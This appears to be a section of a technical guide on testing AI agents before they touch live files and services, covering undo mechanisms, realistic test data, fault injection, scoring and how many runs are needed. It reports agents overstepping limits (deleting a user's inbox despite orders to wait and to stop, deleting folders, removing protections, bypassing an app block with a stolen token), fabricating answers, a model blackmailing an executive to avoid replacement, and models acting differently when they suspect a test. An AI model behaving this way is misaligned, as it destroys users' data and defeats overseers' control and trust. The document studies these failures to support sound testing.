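Undoing a change to a cloud resource often requires a separate action. Yan gives the example of an agent that starts a rented server and then fails a later check. Restoring the project's files would leave the server running, so the system also has to tell the cloud company to shut it down. Deleting a new server is easy, but restoring a deleted one requires a backup.

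*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that takes over this work from the agent. The program logs every tool call and pairs each action with one that undoes it, such as `book_flight` with `cancel_flight`. When a call fails, the program retries it and then looks for an alternative. If both fail, it goes through the log backwards and reverses each completed action, because later actions may depend on earlier ones.

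In their hardest test, an agent had to book flights for three people. The third booking always failed, and the agent then had to cancel the first two. With RAC, the agent left no stray bookings in two of three runs. Without RAC, it failed all three, even with instructions on how to recover. But when the researchers replaced the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the more capable GPT-5.4, the agent failed all three runs even with RAC. Three runs are too few to show how reliable the method is.

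RAC also makes the risky assumption that an action has no effects if it can't find the action's opposite. Sending an email has no opposite, so RAC would leave it out of the clean-up. A safer list would give every tool one of three labels: no effect, reversible or irreversible. The system would then ask a person before taking any irreversible action.

A compensating action may not fully undo the original one. Cancelling a flight may incur a fee, and an email can't be taken back once the customer has read it. A compensating action such as a refund may also time out, leaving the agent unsure whether it went through. *Agent libOS* (2026), which describes a system for running agents, treats each compensating action as a separate operation that needs its own permission. That seems sensible for refunds, since a mistaken refund would lose more money.

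Few agent systems offer any form of undo. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it examined.

### Where simulated services mislead

In a rehearsal, testers can replace an outside service with a simulated one that accepts the agent's requests, records them and returns realistic replies. The agent can then try to send 500 emails or refund 20 customers without affecting anyone.

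A simulation may accept requests that the real service would not. A simple one might accept any payment request with an amount and a customer number, while the real service rejects requests in the wrong currency or stops responding after 100 requests a minute. An agent that used the wrong currency or sent requests too quickly would pass the rehearsal but fail with the real service.

Delays and partial failures are harder to imitate. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes many of the ways real services behave after something goes wrong. The table compares some of them with how a basic simulation behaves.

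| Real service | Basic simulation | Mistake the rehearsal misses |
|---|---|---|
| may finish a request after the agent has seen a timeout | finishes at once or fails | the agent tries again and creates a second invoice |
| may take time to show a new record | shows it immediately | the agent looks too early, finds nothing and creates the record again |
| may forget an idempotency key after a set period | remembers it indefinitely | a late retry repeats the action |
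| may change only some records in a batch before an error | changes all or none | the agent repeats the whole batch |

The first two rows also show a limit of the checks described earlier. Looking up an invoice before retrying is good practice, but if the lookup finds nothing, the first request may still take effect later. The agent can safely retry only if the service recognises repeated requests or guarantees that the first one can no longer take effect.

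Zhu and colleagues tested two language models on simulated jobs with faults of this kind, using a separate program to block unsafe actions throughout. The models reached a confirmed, safe finish in 30 of 58 cases when a planning program also recommended the next step, and in 9 of 58 when it didn't. The planning program had a full list of the delays and failures that could occur, which real services don't supply. Even with that list, it could confirm completion in only 28 of 37 cases in a separate test without a language model. Testers can therefore expect some runs to end with the agent asking a person to find out what happened.

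The simulation also needs to record every request it receives. *UndoBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests how agents recover from faults, checks both the final state and the requests the agent sent. An agent that emails Ana twice may leave the same customer data as one that emails her once, so only the list of requests reveals the mistake. However, each *UndoBench* run contains a single fault, while a real service may have several in one day.

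Many payment companies offer a test mode that runs much of their real software without moving money. This is usually a better starting point than a simulation written from the manual, although its limits and delays may differ from those of the live service. If the tester needs a simulation, they can send the same requests to it and to the test mode, including some deliberately invalid ones, and correct the simulation wherever the replies differ.

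## Choosing test inputs that resemble the live data

An agent can pass a well-isolated rehearsal and still fail on the live data if the test data was easier. This happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer, to sort her email. According to Fortune (2026), she had tried it for weeks on a test inbox. When she asked it to check her real inbox, it started deleting emails without her approval.

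Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts on X. She had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". Her screenshot shows the agent searching for emails and then saying it would trash everything older than February 15 that wasn't on its list of emails to keep. She told it to stop three times between 6:01 and 6:03 pm, but it carried on until she ran to her computer and shut down its processes. Fortune reports that she lost the entire inbox, but in its message afterwards the agent mentions hundreds of emails trashed or archived.

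### What differed between the two inboxes

Yue blames the size of her real inbox, which she called "too huge", and wrote that the agent lost her instruction during compaction. Compaction is when the harness compresses a session that has outgrown the context window, the model's limited working text. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains that emails take up the same space as the conversation, so a large inbox can fill the window by itself.

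Her explanation is plausible, since Zhong and colleagues found other instructions lost in the same way, but the website CoClaw points out that the public record doesn't independently confirm it. When Yue asked the agent whether it remembered her rule, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it," according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. The reply is weak evidence against compaction, because her question had just repeated the rule.

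The test may have differed from the live run in more than the size of the inbox. Tom's Hardware reports that the agent was already archiving old email from other accounts when Yue added the real inbox, so the session contained earlier work in which archiving was allowed. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had also deleted the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's settings files, but told other users she might have missed one. A test with just as many emails but a fresh session might therefore have gone well.

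A tester can check for this problem by making the rehearsal long enough to trigger compaction. Suppose the context window holds 200,000 tokens (pieces of words) and an average email takes up 500. About 400 emails would fill the window, so a test inbox of 50 would be too small to trigger compaction. The harness's log should show when compaction happened, and the tester can check whether the agent still waits for approval after that point.

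The rehearsal should also include an attempt to stop the agent. According to Tom's Hardware, readers told Yue that OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop". All of her messages contained other words.

### Features the test data should copy

Volume is one of many features that can make live data harder to handle than test data.

| Feature of the live data | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Large volume | the harness compresses the session and drops an instruction |
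| Deep folders | the agent lists only the upper levels and misses the files below |
| The same name in several folders | one file overwrites another when the agent gathers them |
| Names that differ only in case | `Lease.pdf` and `lease.pdf` can coexist on most Linux disks, but one overwrites the other on a standard Windows or Mac disk |
| Spaces and symbols in names | the shell splits or expands the name, and the command acts on other files |
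| Non-Latin characters | the agent garbles the text, or treats two identical-looking names as different because they encode an accent differently |
| Long paths | a move takes the path past 260 characters, the limit for many Windows programs |
| Links | a deletion or edit reaches files outside the folder |
| Empty files | the agent deletes a file that another program needs, or copies a cloud placeholder instead of the contents |
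| Very large files | the agent reads one part and saves it over the whole file |
| Locked or read-only files | a batch of moves stops halfway, or the agent removes the protection |
| Wrong extensions | the agent puts a PDF named `.jpg` with the photos |
| Malformed records | an extra comma shifts the remaining values into the wrong columns |
| Files that change during the run | the agent saves an old version over someone's edit |

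Zhong and colleagues collected reports that show several of these features. Codex replaced a 20,000-line file with a snippet. In another case, it ran into access errors on Windows and then deleted files from the user's Documents, Desktop and Dropbox folders. Cursor protected a settings file by checking the exact spelling of its name, so if the disk ignored case, an attacker could have the agent overwrite the file by changing the capitalisation.

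The operating system matters as well as the files. Windows reserves the name `nul`, for example, and Claude Code created files with that name that users couldn't delete. On Linux, a program can delete a read-only file if it has permission to change the folder, whereas Windows normally blocks the deletion. If the live files are on a Windows laptop, a test in a Linux container will miss some of these problems.

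Some features of live data need extra preparation to reproduce. To imitate a colleague working on the same files, the tester can run a script that edits one of them every few seconds. For a sorting job, the test set should include some files that fit no category, because an agent described earlier deleted such files.

### Why a random sample is not enough

A random sample of files from the live folder can miss a troublesome feature. If a share *p* of the files has the feature, the chance that none of *n* randomly chosen files has it is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For a feature found in 1% of files, the chance that a sample of 100 misses it is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or 37%.

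| Share of files with the feature | Chance that 100 random files miss it | Files needed for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.003% | 29 |
| 1% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 2,995 |

Random samples are even worse at capturing relationships between files. Suppose a folder of 10,000 files contains 200 pairs of duplicates. A random sample of 100 files has only about a 2% chance of including both files from at least one pair. An agent that deletes the wrong duplicates would pass almost every test that uses such a sample, because the sample would rarely contain any duplicates to delete.

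Sampling by feature avoids this. The tester runs a read-only script over the live folder to record each file's size, path length, permissions and other features from the table above. They then copy several examples of each feature, or all of them if the feature is rare. Related files have to stay together, so the set needs both files in a duplicate pair and all files that share a name. A random sample is still worth adding, because it may contain a problem that nobody thought to list.

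Zhong and colleagues designed their 112 routine tasks in a similar way, combining 18 operations with five to seven kinds of path. Copilot completed every task inside the project folder but only 86% of those involving symbolic links. Gemini CLI's success rate fell from 92% inside the project to 55% outside it, mostly because its own policy blocked access. A test using only ordinary files in the project folder would have made both look more reliable.

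A set chosen this way contains more hard cases than the live folder, so the agent's overall failure rate on it will be higher than on the live data. The tester can correct for this by weighting each group's failure rate by the group's share of the live data. If 1% of the files in the folder have a certain feature, and the agent mishandles 20% of those files and 0.1% of the rest, the expected failure rate is 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.001 × 0.99, or about 0.3%. In a folder of 10,000 files, about 30 would be damaged.

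### Generating test cases automatically

Property-based testing can find combinations of features that the testers didn't think of. The tester writes down a property that should hold for every input, and a program generates random inputs to try to break it. Hypothesis, a free Python library, is a common tool for this. For a renaming job, the property could be that the folder contains the same number of files afterwards, with the same hashes. The generator creates folders with random mixes of long names, accented characters, duplicates and empty files.

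When a test fails, the tool removes parts of the input and tries again until it finds a small example that still fails. For example, it might reduce a folder of 40 files to two, `a.txt` and `A.txt`. This step, called shrinking, makes the cause much easier to find.

Shrinking works best on ordinary programs, which usually do the same thing every time. An agent may fail on a folder and then pass on a second attempt with the same folder, so shrinking could discard the file that caused the problem. Each attempt also takes time and costs money.

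Many agents write a script to do a large job, and the tester can run that script on thousands of generated folders without using the model. The renaming script that destroyed 883 files would have failed such a test quickly if the tester had run it in zsh, as the agent did. A few dozen folders are more practical for testing the agent itself. The tester can save each folder that causes a failure and run the agent on it several more times.

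### Using real data without exposing it

Real data contains irregularities that people forget to include when they invent test data, but it may also contain names, addresses and bank details. An agent usually sends whatever it reads to the company that runs its model. Masking reduces the risk of exposing sensitive values by replacing them with made-up ones before the test. It isn't always necessary. For example, someone who already lets an agent read their lecture notes gains little by masking them for a test.

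Masking can break the relationships that a job depends on. In the earlier example, two customer records shared an email address, which suggested that they belonged to one person. The table compares two ways of masking those records.

| Record | Original | New random value each time | Same replacement for the same value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | Ana Silva, ana@example.com | Maria Lopez, maria7@example.com | Eva Costa, user88@example.com |
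| 257 | A. Silva, ana@example.com | Tom Reed, tom3@example.com | Raj Patel, user88@example.com |

Replacing an email address with the same substitute everywhere it appears keeps the match between duplicate records, which random replacement would remove. It also keeps links between tables. If the orders table identifies customers by email, for example, each order still belongs to the right customer.

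One way to replace values consistently is with a keyed hash, which depends on a secret key as well as the value. The key has to stay outside the test environment. A hash without a key is less safe, because someone with a list of email addresses could hash each one and look for matches.

Even consistent masking can remove the resemblance between two names. If "Ana Silva" becomes "Eva Costa" and "A. Silva" becomes "Raj Patel", the names no longer look like they belong to the same person. Replacing first names and surnames separately, and keeping initials as initials, would preserve the resemblance.

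Masking tools also tend to tidy data. They may turn an impossible date into a valid one, or replace O'Brien with a name that has no apostrophe, even though apostrophes can break a badly written database command. Masking can also introduce errors that the agent wouldn't meet in the live data. For example, bank account numbers contain check digits, and random replacements fail the check.

The tester can run the feature-counting script on both the original and the masked data to see what masking removed. If the original has 60 malformed phone numbers and the masked copy has none, the tester can add 60 invented malformed numbers to the copy.

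Masking can also leave sensitive details behind. A tool that replaces the name column may miss names in scanned documents, file names and notes fields, such as "Ana called about her rent". A person may still be recognisable from a rare job title and a postcode. The tester should therefore still keep masked data in an isolated environment and delete it when the rehearsals are over.

### Making things go wrong on purpose

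Realistic files still don't show how an agent behaves when an operation fails. Fault injection means causing failures deliberately to find out.

| Fault | How to cause it | What to check afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Full disk | put the test copy on a small virtual disk with little free space | every file is complete, and the agent hasn't deleted an original whose copy failed |
| Refused permission | stop the agent's account from writing to one folder | the agent reports the refusal and leaves the permissions alone |
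| Timeout after a completed write | place a small program between the agent and the tool that performs the write but returns a timeout | the change appears exactly once |
| Interruption midway | end the harness's process after a chosen number of tool calls, then restart it | every original still exists under its old or new name |

The agent can pass the timeout test by checking whether the write succeeded before trying again.

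Some of these faults also happen without a tester causing them. In one of Zhong and colleagues' reports, a part of Claude Code that collected output began reading its own file and filled the disk, writing 696 GB in 23 minutes. Cline temporarily renames a project's `.git` folder while editing, and an interruption left one project without its history. When another user interrupted an edit, Cline deleted the file.

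Several experiments in 2026 injected faults into agents' tools. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four agents 30 tasks involving real files and databases. They used nine kinds of fault in 2,100 runs and compared each answer with the correct one. Depending on the model, the agents answered correctly in 19 to 68% of runs and stated a false answer as fact in 6 to 26%. In most of the remaining runs, they said they couldn't get the data.

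| Fault | Correct answer | False answer | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 40% | 38% | 22% |
| Malformed output | 56% | 16% | 28% |
| Permission refused | 7% | 15% | 78% |
| Timeout | 60% | 15% | 25% |
| Database locked | 55% | 6% | 39% |

Partial data caused the most false answers because it looked normal. In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. The 38% rate of false answers with partial data is probably too low, because in more than a quarter of these runs the fault never occurred or changed nothing. Testers should therefore log whether each injected fault took effect.

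Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the kind of fault matters more than the model does. Their analysis supports this only modestly, because the kind of fault explains about 6% of the variation in false answers and the model explains about 4%.

In a further test, the researchers let agents alter file permissions, and DeepSeek-V4's success rate on tasks where permission was refused rose from 10% to 82%. The researchers counted this as recovery. But if someone had made those files read-only to protect them, an agent would be wrong to remove that protection. Before the run, the tester needs to decide which result counts as a pass.

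In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) measured whether agents notice faults. Six models worked on 24 multi-step tasks, and each fault occurred only once, so the agent could recover. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91% of trials with an explicit error, but in only 59% of trials where the tool returned a plausible but wrong value. They also reported problems in 27% of trials with no injected fault, partly because the test environments produced errors of their own. The 59% therefore overstates how often the agents recognised the wrong value.

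Telling the agent to be careful did little to help with such faults. In Kraishan's study, an instruction to check each result didn't improve detection. Kaynar and colleagues told agents to report missing data and never invent values, which reduced false answers overall from 17% to 14%. The instruction didn't help when the data was partial, since an agent that hasn't noticed missing rows has no reason to report them.

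The two studies agree less on whether reasoning helps. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped agents from writing out their reasoning, false answers rose from 17% to 26%. But Kraishan found that reasoning models detected faults 9 percentage points less often than similar models without a separate reasoning phase. These results could both be right, because Kaynar and colleagues changed how the same agents worked, while Kraishan compared different versions of models. A tester shouldn't assume that a reasoning model will catch bad data.

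Testers also have to choose which faults to inject. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, based their mix on 57,240 public discussions about tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect agents to outside services. About 70% of the failures they identified produced an explicit error. With these faults injected, the average task score fell from 8.1 to 3.2 out of 10. A model with 120 billion parameters kept no greater share of its normal score than a related model with 20 billion.

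Agent mistakes don't account for all of that drop. Around 91% of the faults in the mix were permanent, so some tasks may have been impossible to finish. Iannillo and colleagues also note that people are more likely to report permanent faults than brief ones. Their mix is useful as a stress test, but it doesn't predict how often an agent will fail in normal use. Tests of a file agent should include more wrong and partial data than this mix does, because agents are worse at noticing it.

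*AgentCheck* (Mazumder, 2026) describes a program that makes failures easier to reproduce. It records the real responses from an agent's tools during a run, then replays them with one of 12 kinds of fault added. The developer can try a fix and repeat the run with the same fault. Of five agents, the best passed 105 of 120 scenarios and the worst passed 77. For the worst agent, automatic retries raised the success rate after timeouts to 100%, from as low as 30%. When the fault was outdated data, the same agent succeeded in three or four cases out of ten, regardless of the fix.

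If the agent takes a different path during a replay, AgentCheck sends the agent's later requests to the real tools, so the replay needs the same isolation as any other rehearsal.

### When a model recognises a test

A model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Obvious clues include a folder called `test`, addresses ending in `example.com`, or twenty neat files with the same date.

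Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people and 0.5 for guessing. This shows that the model could tell the two apart when asked, but not that doing so changed its behavior.

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) offers some evidence about behaviour. In a fictional company, Claude Opus 4 learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. The model blackmailed him in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was being tested. Its belief may not have caused the difference, since the runs could have varied in other ways. Blackmail is also very different from renaming files, and both studies used models that are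 now old. Nothing in the reports suggests that Yue's agent recognised her test inbox, and the longer session is a simpler explanation for its behaviour.

Replaying past jobs is a good way to make a test harder for the agent to recognise. Suppose an assistant reorganised a contracts folder last year, and a backup from the day before still exists. The tester restores the backup in a staging environment, gives the agent the original request, and compares its result with the assistant's. The files come from real use, the request sounds like one from a colleague, and the tester knows what a good result looks like.

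The assistant may have made mistakes, and there may be several sensible ways to arrange the contracts, so someone has to check the differences before counting them as errors. The agent may also notice that the newest file is a year old or that the network is blocked. Setting the test machine's clock to the date of the original job removes the first clue.

To check whether signs of a test change the agent's behaviour on a particular job, the tester can run the job on two copies of the same files, one with an obvious label such as `agent-test` and one with the original folder names. If the agent is consistently more careful with the labelled copy, the results from that copy overstate how careful it is in real use. If there is no difference, the label may have no effect, or the agent may be treating both copies as tests.

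## Judging a rehearsal and deciding how many runs are enough

After a rehearsal, the tester decides whether the agent passed. A script lists every difference between the states saved before and after the run, and the tester sorts the differences into three groups. Required differences are the changes the task called for. Permitted differences are harmless by-products, such as a log file. All other differences are unintended.

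Suppose an agent has to rename 200 scanned contracts by date and subject, in a folder that also contains `notes.txt`.

| What the comparison finds | Group |
|---|---|
| `scan001.pdf` is gone, and `2024-03-02 lease.pdf` has the same hash | required |
| `rename-log.txt` is new | permitted |
| `notes.txt` is gone, and no other file has its hash | unintended |
| `scan044.pdf` still has its old name | none, because a required difference is missing |

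A run passes only if every required difference is present and there are no unintended ones. The two conditions are worth recording separately, because an agent that renames 190 of 200 scans and harms nothing has left work unfinished, while one that renames all 200 but deletes `notes.txt` has lost data. A score based on the share of files in the right state would rank the second agent higher, at 99.5% compared with 95%.

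The tester should list the permitted differences before the first run, because afterwards it is tempting to excuse whatever the agent did. The tester won't expect some harmless differences, such as the hidden `.DS_Store` files that a Mac creates. They can look for these by starting the harness on a test copy, asking the agent a question that needs no changes, and comparing the states before and after. If the tester later extends the list, they should rescore all the earlier runs against it.

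### How two benchmarks score the final state

AppWorld and tau2-bench, the sources of the runs in Advani's study of false success, both score the final state, but in different ways.

According to *ProST* (2025), AppWorld's databases hold about 370,000 rows in 101 tables, for around 100 invented users. People wrote assertions for each of the 750 tasks. An assertion is a statement about the final databases that a program can test. An agent can complete a task by any route, as long as every assertion is true at the end. The tests also check for collateral damage, AppWorld's name for changes that a correct solution would not make. In a task to repay a flatmate, for example, the tests could require one payment of the right amount and no changes to anyone's email.

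In tau2-bench's airline and retail tasks, the final database must strictly match the target (*Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, 2026), and a separate check covers what the agent told the customer. In the telecom tasks, the score depends on whether the customer's problem, such as a phone with no mobile data, is resolved (*τ²-Bench*, 2025).

An exact target catches every extra change, including ones nobody predicted. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) also cites the lack of subjective judgement as an advantage of this method. But an exact target fails an agent that reaches a different, equally good result. Assertions allow for several good results, but they catch only the damage that whoever wrote them thought to test for, unless one of them requires everything else to stay the same.

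For the renaming job, the tester can produce an exact target by running a trusted script on a second copy of the folder. A request to sort contracts into sensible folders has many good answers, so assertions suit it better. They could check that every original hash appears as many times as before, that every contract is in a folder, and that nothing else has changed.

### What a correct final state can hide

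A comparison of two states can't detect what happened in between, or anything outside the files and tables it covers.

| What the agent did | Why the comparison misses it | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| read a file of passwords | reading doesn't change the contents | the harness's log |
| deleted a folder, then restored it | the two states are the same | the harness's log |
| emailed a customer twice | the emails are outside the database | the simulated mail service's log |
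| deleted duplicates without the approval it needed | the result is the same as with approval | the harness's log |
| gave the user a wrong account of its work | the account isn't part of the data | its final message, compared with the list of differences |

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) call a run a corrupt success if the agent completes the task but breaks a rule. They tested GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on airline and retail tasks from the predecessor of tau2-bench, with four runs per task. GPT-5 then judged each run, given the company's policy and the correct answer. It checked, for example, whether the agent had followed the policy, described it correctly, reported data accurately and done what it claimed.

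Between 27% and 78% of the runs that the benchmark counted as successes broke at least one of these rules. The agents succeeded in all four runs on between 18% and 58% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of task. When successes that broke a rule were excluded, the range fell to between 2% and 24%.

These figures overstate the danger to data, because an agent that misquotes the refund policy counts as corrupt just like one that pays an unauthorised refund. The exact percentages are also uncertain, because the judge was a language model, the same one as one of the agents. Advani found that language models judged success poorly even with the full task specification. Cao and colleagues did examine 131 cases by hand, and this also exposed faults in the benchmark, including successes that happened by accident in the simulation.

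The idea still applies to file agents. Summer Yue told her agent not to act until she approved. If it had deleted only emails she would have agreed to delete, her inbox would have looked right afterwards, and a comparison of states would have passed an agent that ignored its main safety instruction. A short script can catch this by searching the harness's log for any deletion that comes before an approval. The log records the order of events, so the check does not need a language model as judge.

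### Looking for side effects separately

Sometimes the tester can't save the state, for instance when an agent works on another company's website. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a program called the Universal Verifier that judges such runs from screenshots and the list of the agent's actions.

A language model first writes a list of criteria from the task alone, so that the agent's behaviour can't influence them. For each criterion, the verifier finds the most relevant screenshots and uses them to score the run. It then checks the run again for side effects, such as a warranty the agent bought along with the requested product. This step is separate because nobody can list in advance everything an agent might do wrong.

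The verifier reports how well the agent worked separately from whether the user got the result. An agent that finds the right product but can't get past a login page because it has no password gets full marks for its work, even though the task failed. The same distinction helps when testing file changes. If a locked file stops a batch of renames and the agent reports this without touching the lock, the tester should fix the permissions rather than change the agent.

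Rosset and colleagues compared the verifier with two older verifiers, WebVoyager and WebJudge, on two sets of runs that people had labelled. Accepting a failed run is more dangerous than rejecting a successful one, because a person can recheck a rejected run.

| Verifier and model | Failures accepted, 140 runs | Successes rejected, 140 runs | Failures accepted, 106 runs | Successes rejected, 106 runs |
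|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |

The paper credits these results to the verifier's design, not the newer model, but the table only partly supports this. Switching WebVoyager to GPT-5.2 without changing its design cut the share of failures it accepted from 45% to 10%, although it then rejected many more successes. The results also cover the verifier as a whole, so they don't show how many side effects the extra step catches.

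People make the same mistakes. After reading the verifier's reasoning, the human reviewers changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure.

When the tester can copy the folder or database, the list of unintended differences serves the same purpose as the side-effect step without depending on a model's judgement. A verifier like this one is more useful for apps whose data the tester can't export.

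### How OpenAI tests for destructive actions

AI companies also test their models for destructive behaviour and publish some results in system cards, which describe a new model's tests and risks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) reports that the company's coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits that a user had made during the run. OpenAI therefore trained the new model alongside a simulated user who kept making conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone. This problem also led to a test of whether a model preserves the user's changes and avoids destroying data.

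OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the same training and adds that the Codex harness now includes an instruction for the model to ask the user about conflicting edits. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that model's scores and describes a harder test, in which the agent has to undo its own changes after a long run without undoing the user's. Higher scores are better, and 1 is perfect.

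| Model | Avoided destructive actions | Undid its own changes perfectly after a long run | Preserved the user's work after a long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | not reported | not reported |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 | not reported | not reported |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | not reported | not reported |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.53 |

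GPT-5.3-Codex has the best score in the first column and the worst in the other two, so a good result on one test of destructive actions is weak evidence of how a model will handle a longer job with more files to keep track of. OpenAI also trained its models on situations like the ones in these tests, so they may score lower on an unfamiliar kind of clean-up. The cards' sections on destructive actions don't give the number of test cases, so it is hard to know whether the difference between 0.88 and 0.86 is more than chance.

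Newer models have since replaced all of these. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds a test in simulated workplace software, where ambiguous instructions and similar-looking resources make mistakes easy. Without further guidance, GPT-5.6 Sol took a destructive action in 2.9% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 0.0%. When OpenAI gave the models a confirmation policy, a set of written rules about when to stop and ask the user, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell to 0.0%, the same as the newer model's rate without the policy.

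During a rehearsal, the script that imitates a colleague can record its edits. The final comparison then checks that every recorded edit is still there. If one is missing, the agent has overwritten the colleague's work.

### What 34 flags in 54,218 tasks mean

The Astra card also reports a much larger test, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as a simulation based on real tasks. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 in the same 54,218 tasks, or 0.063% and 0.135%.

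The tasks came from OpenAI employees who had used Codex, the company's coding agent. OpenAI removed the last turn of each conversation and had both models write a new one, with a language model simulating the tool responses. Another model, the monitor, then rated the new turn's severity from 0 to 4. All 34 of Astra's flags were at level 3, which means behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. The card's examples of that level include deleting data from cloud storage without asking and uploading passwords to an unapproved service.

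A flag is therefore a monitor's judgment about a simulated action, which may not involve data loss. The card describes four of Astra's flagged cases, none of which was a deletion. In one, the agent took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. In another, the application blocked the agent from adding test users to a staging workspace, so the agent wrote them directly into the database. If the other 30 cases are similar, the rate of destructive actions was below 0.063%.

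The monitor may also have missed some cases. OpenAI reports that Astra's written reasoning reveals less about misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did. This matters less for deletions, because OpenAI also reports that a monitor can usually recognise highly destructive actions without seeing the reasoning.

The difference between the two models is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance. Astra's reasoning mentioned a possible test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol, and suspecting a test could have made Astra more careful. But when OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model mentioned one, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags than Sol.

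For planning a rehearsal, the most useful part of the result is its scale. OpenAI needed tens of thousands of tasks to count 34 cases, while someone testing a file agent may have time for only a hundred.

### How many runs are enough

Two simple calculations help here. The first gives the chance that an agent with a known success rate will complete several jobs without a failure. The second gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a set of runs without a failure.

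If an agent succeeds 95% of the time and the runs are independent, the chance of ten successes in a row is 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60%.

| Success rate for one run | Ten successes in a row | 100 successes in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

*τ-bench* (2024) introduced a measure of this kind called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* runs of the same task, averaged over the tasks. To estimate it for one task, the tester runs the task *n* times, counts the successes *c*, and works out what share of all possible groups of *k* runs contain only successes:

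pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. With 8 successes in 10 runs and *k* = 3, the estimate is 56/120, or 47%. The similar-looking pass@k is the chance of at least one success in *k* runs. It suits a programmer who can discard bad attempts, but it is the wrong measure for an agent that changes live files on every attempt.

Averages can hide large differences between tasks. In *DUMA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for the security of agents, the average success rate was 72% and pass^5 (success in all five runs of a task) was 60%. If every task had a 72% chance of success, pass^5 would have been only about 20%, so the agents must have succeeded almost every time on some tasks and failed almost every time on others. A tester who finds a 95% success rate should therefore check whether the failures come from one kind of folder. If they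 do, someone who runs the agent on such folders every night will see a failure rate far above 5%.

The chance that *n* independent runs are all clean is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, where *p* is the unknown failure rate. This is the same formula used for random samples of files. Setting it to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. After 100 clean runs, the failure rate could still be about 3%. If it were higher, a tester would see 100 clean runs less than 5% of the time.

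| Clean runs | Highest failure rate still plausible, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 4,800 | 0.06% |

The last row uses roughly the rate of Astra's flags. A tester would need about 4,800 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a fault that rare at least once, which would take 400 hours at five minutes per run. With 100 runs, the chance is only 6%.

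To choose a number of runs, the tester decides what failure rate would be acceptable and divides 3 by it. If someone reviews changes before they take effect and there is a working backup, one bad run in 30 may be tolerable, and 90 clean runs would support that. If a single mistake would be permanent and the acceptable rate is one in 10,000, the tester would need 30,000 clean runs, which is impractical for a folder of contracts. It is more sensible to make the mistake reversible, so that a higher failure rate is acceptable and fewer runs are needed.

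One failure in 100 runs raises the highest plausible failure rate to about 4.7%. If the tester then changes the agent's instructions to fix the problem, they have to start counting again from zero, because the earlier runs tested a different setup. It's also a mistake to repeat small sets of runs until one has no failures, because an agent that fails 5% of the time will get through ten runs without a failure more often than not.

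### When the arithmetic misleads

Both calculations assume that the runs are independent, but runs on the same folder often aren't. Suppose the agent runs ten times on each of ten folders without failing. If a folder's contents completely determine whether the agent succeeds, the 100 runs contain only ten separate trials, and the failure rate for new folders could be as high as 26%. The upper limit will usually lie between that figure and 3%, the limit for 100 independent runs. The tester therefore learns more from adding folders than from adding runs on the same ones.

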